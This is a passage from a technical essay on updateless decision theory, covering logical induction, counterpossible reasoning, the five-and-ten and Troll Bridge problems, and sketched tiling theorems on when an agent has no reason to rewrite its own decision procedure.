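McAllister also objected that an agent that cannot put a limit on its future memory has infinitely many possible observations, so there may be no best policy. Nesov replied that the rule defines what makes a decision optimal and was not meant as a method for computing one. An agent could approximate it, and do better with more resources. This defends UDT 1.1 as a standard but leaves open how an agent with limited time should choose.

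An agent that enumerates policies also has to decide in advance how to respond to anything it might later compute. Suppose it will have to bet tomorrow on a distant digit of pi, with a computer to help. It doesn't need to know the digit today, because one of its policies is to bet on whatever the computer reports, with a separate entry for each of the ten possible answers. But to find that policy by enumeration, it has to anticipate every calculation it might run and every result it might get. A UDT 1.0 agent can wait for the result and evaluate only the entry for it.

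The agent also cannot simply choose a policy now and improve it later. If Dai's copies each reconsidered after being separated, and only copy 1 came to prefer the other winning policy, both would take B and lose. To agree on a policy, the copies must run the same calculation from the same beliefs.

### What the prior still has to do

In UDT 1.1, the prior no longer has to predict the agent's other choices, which was one of its three jobs. In Dai's problem, a UDT 1.0 agent needs four such predictions, because it needs the probability that the other copy takes A for each copy and each option. UDT 1.1 doesn't need them because its mathematical intuition, in McAllister's notation, takes a whole policy instead of a single input and output. Each of the four policies specifies what both copies do, so the prior doesn't include separate beliefs about the other choices, whether the ones that would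 make the agent win here or the forecast of a red press that cost the agent $5 in the button problem.

An agent that conditions on policies must still give each one some probability, but how much does not matter in these problems.

A UDT 1.1 agent must still weigh possible worlds and unproved mathematical claims. Whether it pays in the counterfactual mugging depends on both weightings, as it does for a UDT 1.0 agent.

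This mathematical uncertainty also covers the choices of other agents who are not copies. Dai described a harder version of his problem, with two agents who are identical except in their preferences. Both get nothing if they choose the same option. If they choose differently, the one who takes B gets 5 and the one who takes A gets 4. Each would rather take B, but an agent's policy doesn't determine the other's choice, which it has to predict. Dai suspected that reasoning about correlation would not be enough to produce a fair outcome, since it had failed with two copies who wanted the same thing. He suggested that the agents might need an explicit rule for merging their preferences.

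## Where beliefs about one's own choices come from

A UDT 1.0 agent needs beliefs about its other choices, but the theory doesn't supply them. McAllister wrote suitable beliefs into his agent by hand, while Nesov wanted a general algorithm that would compute them for any problem. Ordinary probability theory can't provide that algorithm, because it requires certainty about what a known program will do.

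The obstacle is the rule that a conclusion must be at least as probable as any premise that implies it. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If φ is true, every premise implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be just as certain of φ. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives this example and traces the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

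The same rule applies to the agent's presses in the button problem, since they follow from its code. An agent that knew its code would have to rule out the press it will not make, so it could not condition on that press. It could remain uncertain if it did not know which program it was, but reading its own code would remove that uncertainty.

Suppositions such as "if this program had pressed green" are counterpossibles, meaning logically impossible counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argue that a decision theory for agents inside their environment needs them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the wider difficulty that a real agent has to reason about itself as one more physical system, whereas traditional models place the agent outside its environment, with a known function from actions to results.

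One response is to apply the rule about implications only after someone has proved the implication. This permits doubt about φ but doesn't determine how much. The probability of φ could be 10%, which seems right for an unknown digit, or it could be 95%.

### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives a sentence a probability of 10% will buy or sell shares in it at 10 cents. The prices change from day to day as the reasoner calculates more.

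A slow theorem prover runs alongside the market and publishes a growing list of proved sentences. By day n, for example, it might have listed everything that Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can prove in n characters or fewer. Traders look at the prices so far and place orders. Suppose a trader finds "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about prime numbers, at 98 cents. It buys four shares in the true sum, sells three in the false one, and sells one in Goldbach's conjecture, for a net cost of $2.47.

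A trader exploits the market if it can gain without limit while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover lists the sentence on day 10, the trader has put at most $5 at risk, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day. Garrabrant and colleagues make this precise by valuing a trader's holdings each day under every assignment of truth values that is consistent, by propositional logic, with the theorems listed so far. The trader exploits the market if these values have a lower bound but no upper bound.

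This also catches inconsistent prices for sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the prover lists "A or B", but neither A nor B is provable. A trader who has bought ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents has paid $5 for holdings now worth at least $10. If those prices persisted, the trader could repeat the purchase indefinitely.

A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it. An efficient trader computes its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can meet this standard for any theorem prover of this kind.

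They also proved that such a market learns patterns well before the theorem prover confirms them. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. The prices of the three possible outputs on input n still come to add up to $1 by day n, even if running the program would take far longer. If they didn't, a trader could buy or sell all three shares and eventually profit from the difference. Similarly, if nobody can efficiently predict the digits of pi, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

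An agent's beliefs about its own acts raise a further difficulty, because the acts may depend on the beliefs. For example, the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" is true and underpriced at 40 cents, but false and overpriced at 60. Garrabrant and colleagues require traders' orders to change continuously with prices, so a trader can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents. The price of such sentences then converges to 50 cents, or to whatever other threshold they mention. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) compares this to a friend with a brain scanner who asks how confident you are that your confidence in this very claim will be below 80% at ten tomorrow. As ten o'clock approaches, your confidence should settle so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will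 show it above or below.

### The trouble with early prices

These guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. Someone could set every price on day 23 to zero, and the inductor would still meet the criterion. The criterion alone therefore does not guarantee sensible prices by any particular day.

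That is a serious problem for updateless decision theory, which tells the agent to act on its earliest beliefs. In the button problem, a designer could set the inductor's prices for the first thousand days so that they predict the other press will be red whatever this one is. The result would still be a logical inductor, and a UDT 1.0 agent that took its prior from any of those days would press red. Demski and colleagues call such an agent's prior "terrible", since its early beliefs can be almost anything and its judgements about what to commit to are basically arbitrary.

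Taking the prior from a later day would help only partly. The theorems don't identify a day that is late enough, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their bounds on the speed of convergence as poor. A later prior would also reflect the results of many calculations, so the agent would be acting updatefully on mathematical information. Demski and colleagues want something in between, an agent that acts on what it has since worked out unless it has a good reason to stick to its older beliefs, but they don't yet have a way to build one.

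Conditional probabilities can be especially unreliable. Garrabrant and colleagues define the probability of A given B as the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B. But an inductor that has not yet learned how "and" works might price "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent, which makes the conditional probability 1,200%. They therefore cap the result at 100%. They also set it to 100% when the price of B is zero, which simplifies their theorems but is useless for making decisions, because an agent considering an act priced at zero would assign 100% to gaining $10 and also 100% to gaining nothing.

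### Acts the agent never takes

Even with unlimited time to learn, an agent may not form good beliefs about acts it never takes. Suppose an agent faces the button problem every day, acts on a logical inductor's current prices, and always presses red. The inductor learns to price "I press green" near zero. It also learns that the two presses always match, which seems to be the fact that should lead the agent to press green.

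It may not be enough. Suppose the price of "this press is green" has fallen to 0.05%, and the price of "both presses are green" to 0.005%. If the prior treats both tries alike, the probability that the presses match is 99.91%. But given that this press is green, the other has only a 10% chance of being green, so green is worth $1 and red nearly $5. The inductor is almost certain that the presses match, but all of its remaining doubt is about cases where one of them is green. A belief like this can confirm itself indefinitely as the price of green approaches zero.

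By one theorem, a logical inductor's price for a sentence never settles at zero unless the sentence is disprovable. But if the agent presses red, "I press green" is disprovable, since anyone with enough time could run the agent's program and see what it does. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent the price of "I press green" from settling at zero. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs about counterpossibilities.

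### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can be mistaken about such acts even if everything it believes is provably true. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and keeps the one it takes. It knows these rules and its own program, which searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y", with x larger than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. If the search ends without one, it takes the $10.

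Let S be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". Suppose the agent can find a proof of S. The agent then takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is also true, because in standard logic a conditional with a false premise is always true. So if S is provable, S is true.

By Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S", it can prove S itself. So S is provable, and given a long enough search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

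Every statement in this argument is true. The mistake is to treat "if I take the $10 I get $0" as a reason not to take the $10, when it is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. Such proofs are called spurious.

A prior can contain the same error in the form of a probability. Suppose the prior assigns a probability of one in a million to the agent taking the $10 bill, and one in ten million to the agent taking it and getting $10. If the agent otherwise gets nothing when it takes the bill, taking it has an expected value of $1. The agent therefore takes the $5 and never finds out that the prior was wrong.

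The standard defence against spurious proofs is the chicken rule. If the agent proves that it will not take some act, it takes that act immediately. Provided its logic is consistent, the agent can then never prove that it will leave the $10. The logic also can't rule out that the chicken rule will apply, because it can't prove its own consistency. The argument for S therefore fails at the step where it concludes that the agent takes the $5. An agent that works with probabilities follows the chicken rule by taking any act that has a probability of zero.

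### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat, a researcher on logical uncertainty, found a problem in which the chicken rule makes the agent choose badly. Demski described it in *Troll Bridge* (2019). An agent wants to cross a river. Crossing the bridge safely is worth 10, and wading through the stream is worth 0. If the agent crosses the bridge for a "dumb" reason, such as faulty logic, a troll will blow up the bridge and the agent will get −10.

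In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Mathematicians generally believe that it is consistent, so the bridge is safe. The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic and takes the act with the highest payoff it can prove. Let X be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that X is provable and that the agent crosses.
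2. The agent crosses only if it has proved a better payoff for crossing than −10.
3. Crossing now has two different provable payoffs. Since the agent does cross, arithmetic can prove that too, by tracing the agent's program. So arithmetic proves that −10 equals some other number, and is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if X is provable, X is true.
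6. By Löb's theorem, X is provable.

The agent finds this proof, proves that the stream is worth 0, and wades.

Demski does not object to the agent's wading, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove its own logic consistent and so has no proof that the bridge is safe. But the agent's certainty that the bridge would have blown up is strange, because the agent is reasoning as though crossing the bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

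In the probabilistic version, the choice itself is a mistake. This agent assigns probability zero to anything its logic refutes. It follows the chicken rule, which makes it cross if its probability of crossing is zero, and otherwise takes the act with the higher expected value. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose the agent can prove X, the claim that crossing brings −10. Then crossing has an expected value of −10, so the agent prefers the stream. Only the chicken rule could make it cross, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. Once again X follows from its own provability, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove it.

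If the agent gave itself a 1% chance of crossing for a bad reason, the expected value of crossing would be 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. The agent never makes this calculation, because it has already proved that crossing leads to the explosion. It would turn back even if the penalty for the explosion were only a millionth of a point.

One reader thought this reasoning sounded sane: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means my logic is inconsistent, so the bridge blows up. Demski replied with an analogy to chess, where a player shouldn't reject a move on the grounds that only a bad player would make it and a bad player would then lose. If sacrificing the queen forces checkmate in four moves, it would be absurd to decline because people who sacrifice their queens usually play badly afterwards. The player has to work out where the move leads before concluding anything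 about their own skill.

Another reader objected that the argument depends on details of the agent's code. Demski answered that the troll can change its rule to suit the code. For example, if the agent crosses whenever the options tie, the troll can count ties as a dumb reason too, and the proof still works.

Updateless decision theory inherits the problem because it also values an act by conditioning on it. Demski compares Troll Bridge to the smoking lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smoking itself is harmless, but an evidential agent may give it up because smoking would be bad news. Crossing the bridge is similarly bad news about the agent's logic. Choosing a whole policy does not help, because the problem contains only one decision.

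*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an earlier version of the example, without the troll. One act was worth 10 if Peano arithmetic was consistent and 0 if not, and the alternative was worth 5. The example was meant as a counterexample to Scott Garrabrant's conjecture that proof length could separate the real consequences of a supposition from the spurious ones.

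### Exploring at random

The simplest remedy is to let the agent experiment, which works in the five-and-ten problem. An agent that picks a bill at random in 2% of rounds will sometimes take the $10 and learn that doing so gets it $10. After that, it still takes the $5 by chance in 1% of rounds, but this costs it only 5 cents a round on average.

In the button problem, as shown earlier, a random press does not test what the other instance would do if deliberation favoured green. Random exploration is worse in Troll Bridge, because it counts as a dumb reason to cross. Suppose the agent explores in 2% of rounds, crosses in half of those, and never crosses otherwise. If the troll blows up the bridge each time, the agent loses an average of 0.1 a round and learns from every crossing that crossing is dangerous. If it also crossed deliberately in the other 98% of rounds, it would average 9.7.

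The Löbian argument also applies to the exploring agent. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing brings −10 in some round. It will not cross deliberately, so if it crosses, either it is exploring or the chicken rule has applied. Both lead to an explosion, and X follows from its own provability as before. Demski claims that the result extends to an exploring agent that uses logical induction, but he omits the proof. Such an agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each round, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing.

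A simple learner that explores but does not reason about proofs can do better. If it initially expects a high enough payoff from crossing, it crosses, gets 10, and keeps crossing. If it initially expects a low payoff, it may never learn otherwise, but this is because of its prior. The agent that reasons about proofs ends up refusing to cross regardless of the probability its prior assigns to a failure.

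Demski also connects exploration to the chicken rule through an intermediate version where the agent takes any act whose probability falls below some small number ε. The theorem about self-referential prices shows why exploration and the chicken rule are close. If the agent would otherwise avoid the act, the sentence "I take this act" is true exactly when the sentence's price is below ε, so a logical inductor's price for the sentence converges to ε. The agent then takes the act at times its own beliefs cannot predict.

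### A bonus for unlikely acts

A commenter proposed a smoother version of this rule in a discussion of the agent-simulates-predictor problem, in which an agent can work out its predictor's forecast before choosing. The agent picks the act *a* that maximises

E(u | a) − T log P(a)

where T is a small positive constant. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so the second term works as a bonus that grows without limit as an act becomes less likely.

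Suppose T = 1, utility is measured in dollars, and logarithms are natural. If the agent spuriously believes that the $10 bill is worth nothing but values the $5 bill correctly, it still takes the $10 once its probability of doing so falls below 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.7%. It can then correct the error if it learns from the result.

But the bonus applies to bad acts as well as underrated ones. Even after the agent values both bills correctly, it takes the $5 whenever its probability of doing so falls below 0.7%. If it does so in about 0.7% of rounds, it loses roughly 3 cents a round. A smaller T reduces this loss, but an undervalued act must then become less probable before the agent tries it. With T = 0.1, the agent would not try the undervalued $10 until its probability of taking it fell to about 2 in 10²².

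The commenter first thought the idea would fail, because the known way of handling self-reference made the agent's predictions random, so the bonus no longer kept conditional beliefs stable. He later reported that a construction with deterministic predictions removed this obstacle. The method is promising, but the discussion itself does not include a published proof.

This would apparently not get the agent across Troll Bridge if the troll also counts the bonus as a dumb reason to cross. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing brings −10. Then only the bonus could make it cross, so the troll would blow up the bridge, and the Löbian argument applies again. The agent would cross very rarely, and the bridge would explode each time.

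These remedies are all meant to keep the probability of each act away from zero. Demski describes the result as a catch-22, because agents need something like the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, but that rule makes them fail Troll Bridge. He allows that Troll Bridge might be too hard, and that agents may have to remain vulnerable to it.

He returned to the problem in 2021 with a different approach, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. On this view, many beliefs about untaken acts can be reasonable, just as many priors can be, and the task is to find the few consistency conditions that rational ones must meet. An agent's estimate of what crossing would bring then need not match what it can prove about crossing. It could prove "if I cross, I get −10" and still cross, so the argument fails where it assumes that such a proof would stop the agent. This lets the agent cross the bridge,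 but it requires valuing acts by something other than the conditional expectations in the UDT formulas. It also reopens the question of which beliefs about untaken acts the agent should start with.

### Sentences too large to price

An agent that uses logical induction would run into a problem of size even if it had good beliefs about its acts. Updateless decision theory considers what the agent would do at every possible observation. But an agent that learns by thinking can change its beliefs without seeing anything new, so Demski and colleagues replace the observation with the agent's complete list of beliefs. A policy then assigns an act to every list of beliefs the agent might come to hold.

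To compare such policies, the agent needs probabilities for the possible lists. But the inductor that Garrabrant and colleagues construct assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences on any day. Suppose that today it assigns them to a thousand sentences, none longer than a hundred characters. A sentence recording all thousand probabilities would be several thousand characters long, so it has no probability today. Tomorrow the inductor can assign probabilities to longer sentences, but the full list of tomorrow's probabilities will be longer still.

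Giving every sentence a price does not solve this. *universal inductors* describes logical inductors built from probability distributions over infinite strings of bits, which do not have this finite limit. But the criterion does not constrain the prices of sentences too large for traders to trade, so someone could change those prices arbitrarily and the market would still be a logical inductor.

In unpublished work, Eisenstat proposed extra rules for these large sentences, and Demski and colleagues set them out in an appendix. He calls the result Bayesian logical induction. It starts with a logical inductor that already obeys the basic laws of probability on each day, and keeps its prices, slightly rounded, for the small sentences. For the large ones it adds three requirements:

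- If the agent learns what a future day's price list will be, it adopts the prices on that list.
- If it learns the lists for several future days, it adopts the latest.
- Today's price for any sentence equals the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by the probability of each list.

Suppose "the other press is green" costs 30 cents today, and tomorrow's list will price it at either 60 or 20 cents. The last requirement then fixes the probabilities of the two lists at 25% and 75%, since 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20 = 30. With more lists or more sentences, the probabilities must make the weighted average of tomorrow's prices equal today's price for every sentence at once. Ordinary logical inductors satisfy a similar condition only in the long run, whereas Eisenstat's rule applies every day.

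The agent can now treat a day of thinking as an ordinary observation. It learns tomorrow's price list and updates on it by conditional probability, which gives UDT a set of possible observations to build policies from. The rounding keeps the number of possible lists finite. It has to become more precise quickly enough to preserve the logical induction criterion, but Demski and colleagues do not say how quickly. They also suggest a version without rounding, which considers lists within a small distance of each other.

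Eisenstat's requirements are so weak that an agent can meet them by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. In the example above, it would give a probability of 1 to a list with the price still at 30 cents, so the average would also be 30 cents. The agent would then consider any change impossible, even though its prices for small sentences probably allow for change. Such a prior would be useless for choosing a policy, since it gives no weight to any belief state except the agent's current one. Demski and colleagues accept that the proposal is incomplete for this reason.

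### Conjectured constraints

To use UDT 1.0, the agent must also condition on statements such as "in this belief state, I press green". These are large sentences too, because they contain the whole list of beliefs. The agent may know what pressing green does but still have no sensible beliefs about pressing green in a state that takes thousands of characters to describe.

Demski and colleagues suggest two ways to carry knowledge over from small sentences to large ones. One is coherence of expected values, which requires the expected value of A plus B to equal the sum of their separate expected values. If the agent expects $4 from one bet and $3 from another, it should expect $7 from both, even if describing the bets requires a large sentence.

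The other, proposed by Martín Soto, is universal instantiation. An agent that believes a general statement should believe its particular cases at least as strongly. If the agent is 95% sure that a matching pair of green presses pays $10 in every belief state, it should be at least 95% sure that this holds in any particular belief state, however long that state's description.

Demski and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that some version of these conditions, together with Bayesian logical induction, would allow UDT 1.0 to work for agents with limited computing power. Soto and Demski had already specified a version of UDT for such agents in 2023 by adding other conditions to logical induction, but Demski and colleagues do not think it was very good.

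The conjectured conditions would still permit the prior that cost the agent $5 in the button problem. That prior gives green an independent 10% chance at each press. Its expected values add up correctly, and it assigns 81% to every press being red, which is less than the 90% it assigns to any one press being red, as universal instantiation requires. An agent that carried these beliefs over perfectly from small sentences to large ones would still press red twice.

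## When choosing one action at a time is safe

Under some priors, a UDT 1.0 agent presses green twice and does as well as an agent that chooses whole policies. A designer who wants to use UDT 1.0's simpler rule needs to know which priors those are, preferably without solving every problem in advance. One way to look for them is to ask whether the agent would want to rewrite itself, because an agent that expects to do badly by choosing one action at a time has a reason to change how it chooses.

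A decision procedure *tiles* if an agent using it has no reason to replace it. Demski and colleagues say that an agent trusts its later self if it would not change that self's behaviour given the chance. Causal decision theory fails this test in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has put money in a closed box only if it expected the agent to leave a second box alone. A causal agent takes both boxes, but before the prediction it would have paid to become an agent that takes only the closed one. Demski and colleagues want tiling results partly because an AI system that could edit its own code might otherwise remove its safeguards.

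Earlier work on tiling studied agents that act only on proofs, and Löb's theorem was an obstacle for them, as it is in Troll Bridge. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that this obstacle disappears when agents reason with probabilities. They knew of no published tiling theorem for UDT, and they offer three as mathematical sketches.

### Fair worlds and UDT 1.1

In this setup, some actions rewrite entries in the agent's policy. Each such action has a double that looks the same from outside but leaves the policy unchanged. If the action is a robot resoldering its own circuits, the double is the robot pretending to use the soldering iron. Every policy that includes rewriting has an *effective policy* that behaves the same way without it. The effective policy replaces each rewriting action with its double and lists the forced actions directly in its table.

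The first assumption, Policy Fairness, is that the agent expects the same utility from any two policies that have the same effective policy. A world that penalises agents for walking east is fair, since they can walk another way, but one that penalises them for being written in C++ is unfair. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because an unfair world could punish any agent that kept its decision procedure.

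Theorem 1 follows almost immediately. A self-rewriting policy has the same value as its effective policy, so a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The theorem holds regardless of what the agent expects its other instances to do.

Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this, because a UDT 1.1 agent makes only one real decision and has no later decision to trust. They want results that respect the Vingean Principle, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff proposed in 2013. Under this principle, an agent should be able to trust its later self without predicting exactly what that self will do. UDT 1.0 fits the principle better, since its agent fills in each entry while still uncertain about the others.

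### Assuming the problem away

For UDT 1.0, Demski and colleagues add a second assumption, Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if some policy π is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy π*, then at every observation the action π recommends must look at least as good as the action π* recommends, when each action is judged on its own.

The independent 10% prior from the button problem violates this assumption. Pressing green twice is the better policy, but green looks worse when the agent judges one press at a time ($1 against $4.50). The correlated 10% prior satisfies the assumption because it leads the agent to press green twice, and no other policy is as good. Independent priors satisfy it when they give green more than a 1/3 chance.

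The proof of Theorem 2 is short:

1. Suppose that at some observation, the agent strictly prefers an action that rewrites its policy.
2. By Policy Fairness, its effective policy is as good as its actual one.
3. By Policy Coordination, the effective policy's action at that observation must look at least as good as the rewriting action.
4. That action rewrites nothing, so the agent did not strictly prefer rewriting after all.

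Without Policy Coordination, the conclusion can fail. Suppose the agent with the independent 10% prior can rewrite itself before the first press. If it keeps its current policy, it expects a 1% chance of $10 and an 81% chance of $5, or $4.15 on average. Rewriting itself to press green both times is worth $10, so it does.

Demski and colleagues object that Theorem 2 assumes what it was meant to explain. The agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good", not because of anything in its decision procedure.

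Policy Coordination is also slightly weaker than Demski and colleagues take it to be. It keeps the agent from getting stuck with a policy that is best entry by entry but poor overall, but only if there are no ties. In Dai's problem of the numbered copies, a prior that treats A and B alike produces a tie. Every action then looks at least as good as every other, so Policy Coordination holds even though neither copy gets anything.

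### An agent that knows its own rule

Theorem 3 tries to base the agent's trust on its knowledge of how it decides. Suppose that at observation o the agent could take a rewriting action m, which forces it to take action b at another observation o′. The theorem uses five assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification.* A rewriting action changes exactly one entry, which is not its own, and cannot force another rewriting action.
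- *Fine-Grained Fairness.* Taking m is worth the same as taking its harmless double in a world where the agent would do b at o′ anyway.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax.* Consider the best pair of actions for o and o′. If the agent supposes only that at o′ it will take "my half of the best pair", whatever that is, it must expect to do at least as well as the best pair itself would do.
- *Action Coordination.* The agent is certain that the action that looks best at o′ on its own is also its half of the best pair.
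- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure.* The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions this will lead to.

The argument is a series of steps, none of which lowers the expected utility. V(a, b) is the expected utility of doing a at o and b at o′, where a ranges over actions that rewrite nothing.

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, m is worth V(double of m, b).
2. This is at most the highest value of V(a, b), if the agent can choose a freely.
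3. That is at most the highest value of V over all pairs, if it can choose the action at o′ as well.
4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects at least this much if it takes the best a and supposes that at o′ it will take its half of the best pair.
5. By Action Coordination, it can instead suppose that at o′ it will take whatever looks best there on its own.
6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, it already believes this, so the supposition adds nothing. What remains is the value of the best ordinary action at o.

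So rewriting is worth no more than the best ordinary action. The agent reaches this conclusion without knowing what it will do at o′, as the Vingean Principle requires.

The button problem shows how much the safety of choosing one action at a time depends on Action Coordination. Under the independent 10% prior, red looks better on its own, but green belongs to the best pair. An agent that understands its own expectations therefore cannot be certain that the action that looks best on its own is part of the best pair. It may even want to rewrite itself for the worse. If it can fix only one press in advance, it values fixing it at red at $4.50, leaving its policy alone at $4.15, and fixing it at green at $1, so it would pay up to 35 cents to guarantee a red press.

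Dai's copies can satisfy every assumption about coordination and still get a bad result. If ties go to A, then A is each copy's best action on its own. A is also part of a best pair for each copy, since "A here, B there" and "B here, A there" both pay $10. But these are different pairs, so when both copies choose A, they get neither. If the prior treats the choices as independent, with A and B equally likely, each copy expects $5, and fixing one copy's choice in advance is also worth $5. The agent therefore sees no gain from fixing one choice, which is the only kind of rewriting that Theorem 3 allows, even though fixing both would be worth $10.

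Demski and colleagues expect that the limit on rewriting could be relaxed considerably, though probably not removed for agents that learn. An agent that permanently changed infinitely many of its entries would never finish observing the consequences.

Another acknowledged weakness is that the assumptions put expectations inside expectations, because the agent has to reason about what its own probabilities will recommend. In 2013, Paul Christiano and others proposed a way to do this without contradiction, but no real computer could carry it out.

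The other weakness is Faith in Joint Argmax, which doesn't allow an agent to know that its choice at o′ will be the best one while being unsure how good the best one is. For example, suppose an agent in the button problem is only 95% sure that its half of the best pair will be green. Pressing green now is worth $9.50, but the best pair is worth $10, so the assumption fails. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean Principle.

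An earlier version of the theorem, included in an appendix, has a simpler coordination assumption, which is that learning what the agent does at one observation never changes which action is best at another. This excludes the button problem under every prior, because green is best if the other press is green and red is best if it is red. Theorem 3 allows the priors under which the agent presses green twice. Both versions assume a prior that leads to good coordination, without explaining how an agent would come to have one.

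### Problems whose parts do not interact

Another approach is to restrict the decision problem. Suppose the total payoff is a sum of parts, each depending only on the agent's action at a single observation. The best policy then consists of the best action for each part, so it seems that a UDT 1.0 agent could not choose wrongly.

An agent that chooses one action at a time can still choose badly if its prior links the choices in the wrong way. Suppose an agent can take or leave $1 at one observation and take or leave $10 at another. Its prior gives it a 50% chance of taking the $10 if it takes the $1, and a 90% chance if it leaves the $1. Taking the $1 has an expected value of $1 + $5 = $6, and leaving it has an expected value of $9. The agent therefore leaves the $1, although taking it has no effect on the $10.

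If the prior treats the choices as independent, this cannot happen. The expected payoff from the other observation is the same whatever the agent does here, so it does not affect the comparison between actions. Additive payoffs and independent beliefs are therefore together enough to make UDT 1.0 safe, but the button problem shows that independent beliefs alone are not.

A weaker restriction applies to the probabilities of observations instead of the payoffs. An environment here is a rule that takes the agent's past observations and its whole policy, and gives a probability for each possible next observation. The whole policy is an input because a predictor might respond to what the agent would do in some other situation. An environment is *locally affine* if each of these probabilities is a constant plus one term for each situation, where the term depends only on how the agent acts in that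 situation.

A locally affine environment takes far fewer numbers to describe than a general one. Suppose the agent acts three times, choosing between two actions, and sees one of two observations after each. It can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations, so it has 2⁷ = 128 policies. A general description needs a probability for every situation under every policy, or 7 × 128 = 896 numbers. A locally affine description needs eight numbers for each situation, a constant and seven contributions, or 56 in total. With ten rounds, the general description grows to about 10³¹¹ numbers and the locally affine one to about a million.

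The counterfactual mugging is locally affine because the chance of a prize on tails depends only on what the agent does on heads. Its payoffs are also additive, since paying costs the agent $10 on heads and gains it the prize on tails, and no other choice affects either payoff.

Whether the button problem is locally affine depends on how the experimenter reports the result. If the experimenter only hands over the prize, the chance of getting $10 is the chance that both presses are green, which is a product of two probabilities and does not split into separate contributions from each press. If the experimenter instead announces the colour of the first press, then the colour of the second, and then pays, the chance of each announcement depends on one press, and the announcements determine the payment. The problem is then locally affine, and an agent with the independent 10% prior still presses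 red twice.

So local affineness does not make UDT 1.0 safe. Even if the chances are additive at every step, the expected payoff multiplies the chances of successive steps, which reintroduces the interaction.

UDT 1.0 with an independent prior can still be understood as a kind of hill climbing. If the prior gives the two presses probabilities g₁ and g₂ of being green, the expected payment is

10g₁g₂ + 5(1 − g₁)(1 − g₂).

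A slight increase in g₁ changes this at a rate of 15g₂ − 5, which is positive when g₂ is above 1/3. The agent presses green in exactly those cases. It is hill climbing, starting from the policy it expects to follow and moving in whichever direction seems to lead uphill. Hill climbing often works well when there are many directions to move in, but it can stop at the lower of two peaks, which here is pressing red twice.

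### How far early commitments can reach

Local affineness is more useful against another danger, that an updateless agent might keep following commitments that made sense only early on, when it knew little. Measuring this danger requires quantifying how strongly each later choice influences an earlier event.

With two actions and two observations, the *influence* of situation s on situation h is how much switching actions at s changes the probability of what comes after h. If switching raises a probability from 40% to 43%, the influence is 0.03. An *influence measure* for h lists the influence of every s on h. In the mugging, the influence of the request on the prize is how much more likely Omega is to predict payment if the agent pays than if it refuses. This is the gap between the probabilities r and s defined earlier, and it is 1 for a perfect predictor.

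An agent choosing an action in some situation has to weigh two effects. The action affects what happens next, which matters in proportion to the prior probability of reaching the situation. It may also affect the first observation, which a predictor may have chosen in response to the agent's policy. If the stakes are similar, the second effect can outweigh the first only when the action's influence on the first observation is at least as large as the probability of reaching the situation.

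In a locally affine environment, the influences on the first observation cannot add up to more than 1. Suppose one policy always takes the action that makes that observation most likely, and another always takes the action that makes it least likely. The observation's probabilities under these two policies differ by the sum of all the influences. Both probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the sum cannot exceed 1.

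This limits how often the agent defers to its earliest self. The expected number of times it does so is the sum of the probabilities of the situations where it defers. Each probability is no larger than the corresponding influence, so their sum is also at most 1. By the same reasoning, the agent defers to considerations about its first ten observations at most ten times on average, however long it lives.

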